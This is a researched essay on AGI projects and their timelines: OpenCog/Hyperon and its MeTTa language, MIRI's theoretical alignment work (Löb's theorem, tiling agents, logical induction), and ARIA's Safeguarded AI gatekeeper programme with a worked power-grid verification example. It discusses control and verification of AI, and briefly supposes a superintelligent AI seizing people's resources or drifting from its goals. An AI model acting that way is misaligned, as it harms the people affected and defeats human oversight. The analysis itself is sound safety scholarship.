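By about 2020, OpenCog's developers had found the software too hard to use and too hard to run at large scale. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a standard program for building neural networks, but OpenCog was so much slower than the networks that the combination was inefficient. The developers kept the AtomSpace and the theory of cognitive synergy, and redesigned almost everything else.

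The largest change was a new programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are themselves Atoms. Here is a small invented example:

```
(= (barks Rex) True)
(= (wags-tail Rex) True)
(= (dog $x) (and (barks $x) (wags-tail $x)))
! (dog Rex)
```

The exclamation mark makes MeTTa evaluate `(dog Rex)`. MeTTa searches the AtomSpace for an equality whose left side matches that expression and finds the third line. It then replaces `$x` with Rex, which gives two new expressions to evaluate. Both match lines that end in True, so the answer is True. A programmer can also leave `$x` as a variable in the query, and MeTTa returns Rex as the value that fits.

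Cyc could do much the same with Socrates, but in Hyperon the reasoning methods can also be written in MeTTa. Potapov explained that a system cannot reason about code in an ordinary language such as Python, but it can search, analyse and rewrite a MeTTa program like any other knowledge. Within a few years of starting on the language, he and his colleagues also wrote a formal definition of how MeTTa programs run.

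Goertzel had decided in the 1990s that serious AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because many had found thirty years later that they had spent their careers on the language. He thought Hyperon would be different because his team had already built prototypes and knew what it needed.

In 2023 the team planned an alpha version, an early release for developers, for around the end of March 2024. Robotics and Automation News later reported that the SingularityNET Foundation, which Goertzel heads, had unveiled "Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1" at the Web Summit in Lisbon. In the ASI Alliance's announcement, Goertzel said the AtomSpace and MeTTa were now extremely fast and scalable, but there was "still work to be done on the framework". In January 2026 he described Hyperon as one of several approaches people were still pursuing.

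The state of the integration is less clear. Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*, a machine-made summary of an undated video, describes a two-stage plan. The first stage is a tool for coordinating language models in research. PLN and MOSES would work together over a shared AtomSpace only in the second stage. If the summary is accurate, Goertzel's team is still planning a combination it had scheduled for December 2012.

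### Goertzel's later forecasts

Goertzel has continued to give dates. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) acknowledged the "profound difficulty" of estimating how long such a project would take, but projected that their route to human-level AGI could potentially be completed in a decade or less. In a 2020 Forbes interview, quoted in Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, Goertzel thought it fairly likely that Hyperon could reach human-level AGI in five to seven years with reasonable funding. His latest forecast is in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026).

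| Date of statement | Forecast for human-level AGI | Whose system |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Mid-2002 | Webmind |
| 2011 | 2019–2021 | OpenCog |
| 2014 | By about 2024 | One following Goertzel and Yu's roadmap |
| 2020 | 2025–2027, with reasonable funding | Hyperon |
| 2023 | 2026–2033 | Not specified, but plausibly Hyperon |
| January 2026 | 2027–2028 as a best guess; 2026 possible but not probable | Anyone's |

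The last column matters for scoring these forecasts. Until 2020 Goertzel was mostly predicting when his own design would succeed. In 2026 he was predicting when any team would succeed, and he named the approach of Yann LeCun, a neural-network researcher, alongside his own. If another company builds human-level AGI in 2027, Goertzel will have been right about the date, but that won't show that OpenCog's plan was sound.

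Goertzel's predictions about deep learning, the competing method, have done worse. In 2020 he expected deep neural networks to stall fairly soon. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's neural-network model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9 percent when the testing software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too, but neither defined the term. Whether or not they are right, deep learning did not stall as Goertzel expected.

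### Was it the money?

Goertzel told Forbes in 2020 that the main obstacles were computing infrastructure poorly suited to AGI and a lack of funding. He thought companies with plenty of money and computing infrastructure, such as Google and OpenAI, were using them to pursue "intellectual dead ends".

Linas Vepstas, who wrote much of OpenCog's software for searching the AtomSpace, had made a similar point in January 2019. He compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can take part with binoculars but important discoveries need something like the Hubble telescope. Matt Mahoney, who had asked him about OpenCog's future, posted a much harsher assessment to a mailing list. Mahoney wrote that the vision and program-learning components had never run on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems. He also thought that the AtomSpace scaled poorly across several machines, that the parts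 had never been integrated, and that investors and developers had lost interest. Vepstas replied that it was a "very nice post" and that they seemed to be on the same wavelength. He may not have agreed with every detail, but he evidently didn't think the assessment was badly wrong.

The funding explanation has considerable merit. OpenCog's budget was always far smaller than that of a large AI laboratory, and the 2011 draft proposal allowed only $25,000 a year for most of the programmers it planned to hire. Much of the money OpenCog did receive was meant for other work. The Hong Kong government and Novamente jointly funded a project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University whose end product was a tool for video-game developers. The robotics work served Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia, where Goertzel was chief scientist. Lenat had the same problem with customers who wanted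 databases.

But the explanation does not fit the schedules very well. The public roadmap presented extra money as a way to go faster, and said it tried to balance ambition with realism. The wiki said that most of its milestones for 2011 and 2012 should be achievable with existing funds. The exceptions were broadly in vision and language. Joining MOSES to PLN, which would have been the first real test of the central hypothesis, was not obviously one of the exceptions.

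Webmind also fits this account poorly. It had more than 40 researchers and developers at times, well over twice the staff in the toddler proposal. The money ran out before the team finished its work, but the system they completed in 2001 was far too slow, and they already had to redesign parts of it. Goertzel wrote that year that "there wasn't really any way to speed up the progress", because they had needed to explore dead ends to learn what would work. He wished he had secured five years of funding at the start. That might have kept the team together, but they still would not have known in advance which designs would fail.

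OpenCog also had more support than the phrase "lack of funding" suggests. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped Novamente create it in 2008. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) lists Goertzel as a former research director of the institute. In December 2017 SingularityNET, which Goertzel founded to let AI programs trade services over a decentralised network, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens, twelve times the budget for the toddler project. The buyers were paying for the network, so only part of the money could have gone to AGI research. Even so, within about three years the developers had concluded that OpenCog needed rebuilding.

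Goertzel gave other reasons in 2023. He said the project had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of volunteers, partly because the software was never easy to use and had no simple demonstrations for newcomers. More money would have helped with both problems. With a steady budget, OpenCog would probably have got further, and its developers might have discovered its limits years earlier. Nothing in the record suggests that it would have reached human level by 2021, because nobody has yet shown that combining its parts produces abilities they lack separately.

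### How such a system would be made beneficial

Goertzel thinks AGI is so radical a technology that strong guarantees of its safety are unlikely. He also thinks no country will slow down in developing it, because its rivals would overtake it. But he sees no good reason to believe that bad outcomes are highly likely. He argues that anger, jealousy and selfishness may be accidents of human evolution, so a machine could be more compassionate than any person.

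He therefore proposes that developers give early systems work that helps people, such as healthcare and education, because he finds it intuitive that this will shape the systems' attitudes. He also wants control spread widely, because he fears a powerful AGI in the hands of one company or government. Spreading control would make it harder for a small group to misuse the system, but it might also make a faulty system harder to switch off.

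The most concrete proposal uses a language model as a guide to ordinary human ethics. Before Hyperon acted, it would use the model to predict how most people would judge the action, and a favourable judgement would be one of its main goals. Goertzel and colleagues report experiments in which such models were better than most individuals at predicting what highly ethical people would do. They concluded that it is easier for a model to know human ethics than to resist people who try to trick it. PLN would therefore check the model's answers.

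Byrnes's argument about motives applies here. A system can predict moral judgements accurately without caring about them, and good behaviour in a hospital would not prove that it cared. Goertzel answers that compassionate goals can be part of the design, but he has not shown how to keep them there. In a scheme he calls GOLEM, one program acts in the world while another searches for improvements to its code, tests each change before installing it, and can undo it if something goes wrong. He would prefer to let the top-level goals change too, but more slowly. He suspects that any drift in such a system would be towards compassion, but admits that this view is "guided more by intuition than by rigorous results".

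OpenCog is far from a safety-first architecture, even though people can read much of the AtomSpace. MeTTa's formal definition could help someone prove things about a particular program, but the developers hope that later versions will redesign themselves, which raises the same difficulty as Soar's learned rules. The public roadmap set aside 2019–2021 for assessing whether the system's goals would remain stable, the same period in which it scheduled human-level AGI. It also included plans to keep ethics in mind throughout and to consult the Singularity Institute at that stage.

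## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: building the theory before the system

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, helped to create OpenCog but put safety first in its own work. From about 2003, its researchers tried to work out how to build a machine much more intelligent than people without causing a catastrophe, and they wanted the answer before anyone built such a machine. They did not succeed, and MIRI now campaigns for governments to halt the development of these machines.

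### A target date of 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000, at age twenty, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) describes their initial goal as creating smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They were not yet trying to make AI safe, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

Yudkowsky had already proposed, in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself until it was more intelligent. He thought the best existing example was Lenat's program EURISKO. The target date, he wrote, "should be set at 2010, with 2005 being preferable". He chose this date because he feared that someone would otherwise develop nanotechnology first and destroy humanity with it, not because he considered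 it the most likely. When he announced the plan on 1 January 2000, he added the condition that work had to start soon.

In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) hoped that the institute would be testing an AI in July 2007. By January 2001 his date was 2008. In a mailing-list discussion called *What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", meaning a cluster of ordinary computers. Another member asked where she could find the project plan, the funding and the staff. In another message there, Yudkowsky said that the range still extended to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late.

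His estimate of the effort had fallen sharply. The original plan relied on open-source volunteers and a new AI industry, because he thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build. Within a year of founding the institute, he expected that a private research team could build one. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, and cited no working part of one.

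Around 2003 the institute dropped its plan to build an AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky had concluded that he was completely wrong about intelligence and morality. The dates were for that plan, which the institute gave up before any of them arrived, so it would be unfair to call MIRI sixteen years late.

### From building a mind to studying one

If a very intelligent machine will not be good by default, its builders have to know how to give it the right aims. Yudkowsky and his colleagues came to think that nobody understood this problem well enough to state it precisely. They spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community of people interested in the risks from such machines, and made mathematical research their main focus in 2013.

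Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who became MIRI's executive director, called the purpose of this research "deconfusion". In MIRI's *2018 Update* he explained the idea with a childhood puzzle. If 8 plus infinity is infinity, what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides? Neither a ten-year-old nor the best mathematicians of 1700 could answer sensibly, but later mathematicians worked out better concepts that students can now learn. Soares hoped to do the same for ideas such as "aiming" an intelligent system at a goal. He did not expect the results to tell engineers directly how to build a safe AI.

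The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) explains why the work matters in practice. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent machine would have a reason to take the resources people are using, even if nobody made it hostile. MIRI chose problems about an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself. One problem is how such an agent could trust a successor.

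### Why an agent cannot simply trust a copy of itself

Suppose an AI runs a power station. It acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference called T. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same policy with the same T. The AI cannot check each of the successor's decisions in advance, because it would then have to do all the successor's thinking itself. It needs a general argument, and the obvious one is short:

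1. The successor will act only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The AI can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. It must also prove line 2, using only T, even though that line looks harmless.

The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that rules this out. It applies to any T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and to any statement P. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. If P is "switching off the cooling pumps is safe", then an AI that could prove line 2 for this action could also prove that the action is safe. The same holds for every other action, so the AI's safety check would be worthless.

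Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then P is true", and assume that T can prove line 2 for P.

1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can also prove that it proves L. Combining this with L gives a proof of P. So if T proves L, T proves P.
2. By assumption, if T proves P, then P is true. So if T proves L, then P is true.
3. That conclusion is L. Since T can reproduce the reasoning in steps 1 and 2, T proves L.
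4. By step 1, T proves P.

None of these steps depends on what the pumps do. A theory that proves only true statements therefore cannot prove line 2 for any dangerous action.

One workaround is to give the successor weaker mathematics. Suppose the AI uses T plus an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. It can approve a successor that uses plain T, but that successor cannot approve another like itself. An AI that starts with ten such axioms, added one at a time, each stating that whatever the theory so far proves is true, can approve ten generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before. MIRI's researchers wanted an agent that could approve an endless line of successors at least as capable as itself. They called this the tiling agents problem.

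The difficulty arises mainly when a system has to approve its own changes. Engineers who check each new version themselves can use a stronger theory than the system does. They lose that option if the system redesigns itself faster than they can follow. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) describes Andrew Critch's generalisation of Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources, so restricting the system to proofs of limited length does not obviously help.

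In 2018 Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". MIRI's long list of research highlights two years later includes no such paper.

### Logical induction

People seldom wait for a proof before they act, so a more realistic agent would use probabilities. But standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Probability theory requires a conclusion to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

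*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to assign sensible probabilities to such statements. It treats a statement's probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

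Suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and for a certain input, shares in the three answers cost 40, 40 and 30 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.10. Exactly one answer will turn out to be right, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents. If the trader could keep doing this forever, the profits would have no limit. The algorithm therefore has to learn to make the three prices add up to $1, even for inputs on which nobody has had time to run the program.

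Many other useful properties follow from the same rule. If the distant digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent. It also learns to rely on its later probabilities. Assuming that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90 percent or more. This is a probabilistic counterpart of line 2 in the power station argument, and it avoids the paradoxes of self-reference.

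The algorithm does not solve the whole successor problem, because it forms beliefs but does not choose actions. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledged that it uses its resources inefficiently and that its good properties appear only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. They called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Safety engineers need to know what a system will do at a given time, and a long-run guarantee can be too weak to establish that. One of their theorems shows that someone could ruin all the algorithm's beliefs on day 23 and it would still meet the definition.

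### The private search for new foundations

In 2017 MIRI began a more practical programme, which Soares described in the 2018 update. Its researchers wanted to replace gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, with "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be transparent from the start and as broadly applicable. They also hoped to make parts of a system's thinking easy to understand without going back to traditional symbolic AI. They wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a language that suits mathematical reasoning about programs.

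This was the closest MIRI came to designing a safety-first architecture. Soares warned that the new methods would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and that outsiders would have to judge progress mostly by abstract arguments. He gave no date, but he thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before someone built AGI, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

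Few outsiders could judge the technical work, because MIRI had decided to keep most new results private. Soares was unsure whether a good theory of safe AI would also help people build dangerous AI. He thought it might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation and makes computing more reliable but no faster. Publishing such a theory would be harmless. But it might instead be like probability theory, which helped people invent modern machine learning. He also said that researchers had been holding back from promising ideas because they worried about where these might lead, and that they thought more freely in private. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism.

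Two years later the main project was over. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the cause was their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They stopped partly because they thought AGI might arrive before research at the project's pace could matter. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

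Lack of money does not explain the failure. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million for MIRI in 2020, and the institute felt secure enough to skip its usual fundraiser that winter. MIRI had about 30 staff at the end of 2019. That many staff from 2017 through 2020 would amount to 120 person-years, including administrators and people on other projects. The new programme probably used well under a tenth of the labour that went into Cyc.

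### From research to a campaign

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and did not find one it believed in. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained the decision in January 2024. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median was nine years. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Bourgon thought a campaign for an international halt was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

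The accounts show how much MIRI's work has changed. The figures for 2019 are from MIRI (2019), those for 2020, 2022 and 2026 are from MIRI (2025), and the rest are from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

| Year | Total spending | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $6 million | | |
| 2020 (largest team) | $7.7 million | | |
| 2022 (after cuts) | $5.4 million | | |
| 2024 | $6.5 million | $3.2 million | $1.8 million |
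| 2025 | $7.7 million | $1.8 million | $3.8 million |
| 2026 (projected) | $8 million | $2.3 million | $3.2 million |

Even the research column overstates the work on safe AI, because MIRI counts most of its policy studies as research. At the end of 2025, MIRI said it still did "a small amount" of technical work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the right aims. Its communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller that year. Another team had drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence.

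Donors have supported the change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal, and that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. These gifts roughly tripled the institute's reserves. In 2026 MIRI published policy memos and started a news service called AI StopWatch.

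The institute's leaders remain pessimistic. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

### Why the theory did not arrive in time

MIRI's own explanation is that the problem is too hard for the time available. In *MIRI’s 2024 End-of-Year Update*, Vermeer (2024) wrote that research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This is partly a judgement about the deadline, since staff who expected AGI in 2100 might have called the same results a reasonable start. Soares was less definite in 2020, when he wrote that he could not rule out that MIRI had simply carried out the work badly.

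Critics think MIRI's theory had too little contact with working AI systems. In the comments on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader quotes Clara Collier's review in Asterisk magazine, which points out that the systems Yudkowsky described in 2008 had hand-written code and that his conclusions stayed the same when neural networks became dominant. Another commenter argues that predictions about future machines have to be based on the details of how real ones work. In a footnote to Bourgon's 2024 announcement, a MIRI staff member also disagreed with the new priorities and wanted MIRI to hire more researchers who run experiments.

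The criticism fits the work on successors and logical induction fairly well, because MIRI's researchers had no equivalent of ACT-R's laboratory experiments. The criticism fits the 2017 programme less well, because there MIRI tried to get feedback from software and also failed. MIRI has not published enough of that work for outsiders to judge whether the software was a useful test.

Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied to Collier's point in the same comments. He said the type of AI had never been crucial to Yudkowsky's argument, because any system powerful enough to do what people want would be very hard to make safe, and harder still if nobody designed its parts. That may be a good defence of MIRI's warnings, but it does not show that MIRI took the right approach in its research.

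Defenders of the research say that MIRI never promised a finished theory by a particular date. Soares wrote in 2018 that AI researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to, because it was meant to clarify a confused subject. In the fundraiser comments, a MIRI employee called the early theoretical work "a slam dunk" because its ideas have become basic to discussions of how AI agents reason. The employee also thought a later research push was the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

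They are right about the dates, since Soares gave none for either the early theory or the 2017 programme. But MIRI did have a deadline, the arrival of AGI, and its leaders stopped because they no longer expected to meet it. About seventeen years of work, by a small group for most of that time, did not produce a theory good enough to start building from. Safety-first projects with a narrower aim may not have to wait for such a theory. For example, the teams that the British government pays to seek mathematical guarantees for AI in particular uses may not need to solve the successor problem at all.

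## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme: overtaken by faster AI progress

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK Parliament created to fund speculative research. It started in 2024 to show that people can use very capable AI safely if the AI's outputs must pass a mathematical check before they affect the world. Within about two years, ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part of the plan and moved the applications from power grids and supply chains towards cybersecurity. It made these changes because AI elsewhere had improved faster than the programme's leaders expected, not because the programme had missed a deadline. The faster progress made part of their plan unnecessary and another part less useful.

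### A gatekeeper for AI

Developers usually test an AI model by asking it a long list of questions or having skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argued in its first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), that such tests can reveal a danger but give little assurance that none remains, because nobody can try everything. He wanted a guarantee covering every starting situation within a defined range, including untested ones.

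He and sixteen co-authors, Stuart Russell among them, call this general approach "guaranteed safe AI". In the version that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe, it needs three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI took a given action
- a safety specification, which states in the same mathematical terms which outcomes are acceptable
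- a verifier, which checks the AI's plan against the specification and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm

Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. The AI behind it can be a neural network that nobody understands, if its plans pass the check. People only have to understand the world model and the specification. This requires much less than Russell's own well-founded AI, in which engineers can analyse every component.

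Dalrymple also rejected Cyc's way of writing knowledge down. He thought the world was too complicated for people to fix the categories of a world model in advance. The programme would instead create a general mathematical language, and AI assistants would use it to write most of each model under expert supervision. AI would also search for the proofs. People would have to trust only a small program that checks them, because a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find.

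### Balancing a power grid

Dalrymple's thesis named electricity grids as a possible early demonstration. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which an AI schedules a region's supply for the next hour. The world model contains four statements:

- Demand will be between 870 and 930 megawatts (MW).
- A wind farm will supply between 150 and 250 MW.
- A battery can add up to 50 MW.
- A gas plant will supply what the AI schedules, apart from a 1 in 50,000 chance that it breaks down.

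The model gives only ranges for demand and wind, because the engineers do not trust themselves to assign probabilities within them. The specification requires the chance of a shortage to stay below 1 in 10,000 wherever demand and wind fall in their ranges. The verifier therefore looks at the worst case, with the highest demand and the least wind:

```
Plan A, gas at 700 MW:  700 + 150 + 50 = 900, less than 930
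Plan B, gas at 740 MW:  740 + 150 + 50 = 940, more than 930
```

The verifier rejects plan A and reports the case in which the plan fails. Plan B passes because a shortage can happen only if the gas plant breaks down, and the chance of that is 1 in 50,000.

Any of the three parts could still be wrong. If the battery delivers only 30 MW in cold weather, Plan B supplies 920 MW in the worst case and there is a blackout, even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification is also flawed because it only compares supply with demand. A plan that disconnects a whole district would pass, since this lowers demand. Dalrymple's own sample specification is better because it limits the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. But someone must define "harmed" in terms that the world model can calculate.

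The verifier is probably the most reliable part, though it could contain a bug, or the software running the grid could differ from the version it checked. The verifier might also provide weaker evidence than a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Dalrymple's revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) widened the programme to include level 7, where an estimate is certain to become correct only if the computer runs long enough. MIRI's logical induction has the same limitation.

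Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If the grid model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong in any hour, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.98 percent for a day, but only about 92 percent for a year. To reduce the yearly risk from model errors to 1 in 10,000, the engineers would need an hourly error rate of about 1 in 88 million. They would then expect one error in 10,000 years of operation, so they could not confirm the rate from the grid's own records.

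### Whether guarantees can reach the open world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that it will soon give strong protection against major AI threats. He gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely on Mars. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a related point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could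 go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence from within the group that wrote the framework, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. The statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. Engineers can therefore widen the ranges in a model until they are confident that reality lies inside them. A monitor can also compare the model with incoming data and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. The essay adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this approach at least makes them explicit.

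This is a good answer for the power grid, but wider ranges have a drawback. If the engineers allow for a battery that delivers nothing, the AI has to schedule 780 MW of gas instead of 740, which may be acceptable. The drawback is much greater for an AI that advises the public, because people might do almost anything with the advice. If the world model allows for all of it, hardly any useful advice will pass. To allow for less, the model's builders need to predict how people behave, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to AGI.

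Another of their arguments for optimism is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. This does not quite follow, because the AI's own model may be unreadable to people, and the gatekeeper needs one that people can audit. A dangerous AI also needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover everything that might happen.

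Dickson also doubted that guarantees could extend beyond short periods. The defenders reply that short guarantees are enough if the system can be checked again before each period ends and switched to a backup controller if it fails the check. That works when there is a safe state to return to, as there usually is on a grid. It would not help with an irreversible action, such as publishing the design of a virus.

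The critics therefore have a strong case against guarantees for a general-purpose AI, but a much weaker one against guarantees for a particular machine in a well-understood setting. ARIA had promised to demonstrate only the second kind of guarantee, in at least one narrow field.

### The plan of 2024

The first thesis divided the work into three areas. Mathematicians and programmers would create the modelling language and proof-checking tools and publish their work openly. A machine-learning team would adapt the best available AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that could pass the check. Other teams would apply the results in industry.

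ARIA started with the theory, funding the 22 projects listed on its *Safeguarded AI* site. It then turned to applications with a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to study their customers' needs until March 2026. Two to four teams would then share about £8 million more to build products. The programme was to last four years, with a stretch goal of having an operator, such as a grid company, use the system in its real operations by 2028.

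A single organisation was to do the machine-learning work. ARIA (2025) set aside £1 million for up to five teams to prepare full proposals and £18 million for the winner, which had to be a British non-profit with very strong security and a board whose only duty was to humanity and society. Dalrymple wanted these conditions because a method for making AI follow any specification would also help people who wrote harmful specifications.

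All this was meant to serve a larger goal. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade the leading AI powers to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers until the most dangerous period had passed. He modelled the choice as a game between two players who can each wait, meaning accept the restriction, or race. The best outcome scores 1 and an AI catastrophe scores 0. If the restricted period lasts ten years, and restricted AI yields about 17 percent of the profits of unrestricted AI during that time, a player's expected scores are:

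| | The other player waits | The other player races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best to wait if the other does, so an agreement could hold. The thesis put the current perception at thirty years and 3 percent. With those inputs, each player in the same model gets about 0.23 if both wait and 0.28 if both race, so neither would want the agreement. How long a safety-first route takes, and how long people believe it takes, was therefore central to the programme's purpose.

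The ten years are Dalrymple's assumption about what a successful programme would reveal, not an estimate derived from a list of tasks. The scores also depend on a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, which he did not measure but chose as the least confident value.

### What ARIA cancelled

Applications for the £18 million award closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA's call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set 17 November for telling applicants the result. ARIA never made the award. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible so close to the closing date, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

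The theory work also narrowed. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post by a mathematician who knew many of the researchers, reported that Dalrymple had freed all but a few teams to work on whatever they liked instead of the main project. The remaining group was to write a 300-page account of the mathematics by September 2026.

ARIA then dropped the second round of industrial applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director. In May 2026 she published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves the £18 million to the tools and keeps the finishing date at the end of 2027.

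| Planned result | Original date | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning organisation starts work | Early 2026 | Cancelled the award |
| Choice of two to four industrial applications | July 2026 | Dropped the call and turned to cybersecurity |
| Full definition of the modelling language | September 2026 | Kept the date, with fewer teams |
| Finished software tools | August or September 2027 | Gave the tools more money and a wider purpose |
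| Products or pilots in industry | End of 2027 | Replaced them with demonstrations led by cybersecurity |

ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software and prove its main security properties, with AI doing much of the work. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page says a central partner will test each system by attacking it. The autumn round closed on 31 October 2026, with results due a month later, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

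### Two ways of being overtaken

Under the audit questions, this is a pivot. It is not slippage, because the work had not started and every date in the table was still in the future when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award. The pivot is unusual because the same government agency paid for Safeguarded AI throughout, whereas Cyc's goals shifted as its customers wanted different products. The plan was overtaken, meaning that progress elsewhere made its intended result unnecessary or less useful before it was due.

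The machine-learning phase became unnecessary. Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the same trend. He now expected many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop to "come online soon by default". ARIA had anticipated this possibility earlier in the year, when it asked applicants to forecast how much general AI progress would improve their results.

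His reasoning is persuasive for proof-writing, which AI companies were already working on. It is less clear that they would produce good models of power grids, or controllers that a verifier can check. They would certainly not supply the independent non-profit organisation that ARIA had wanted. The programme also depends more on the companies' AI models than before, and Ammann lists as an open question whether such models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

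The industrial applications became less useful for a different reason. They were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than as a chatbot anyone can use. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, this relied on the hypothesis that the riskiest AI might not become openly available, which rapid progress had falsified. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This is consistent with the rapid progress, because the more a country can gain from unrestricted AI today, the more it gives up by waiting.

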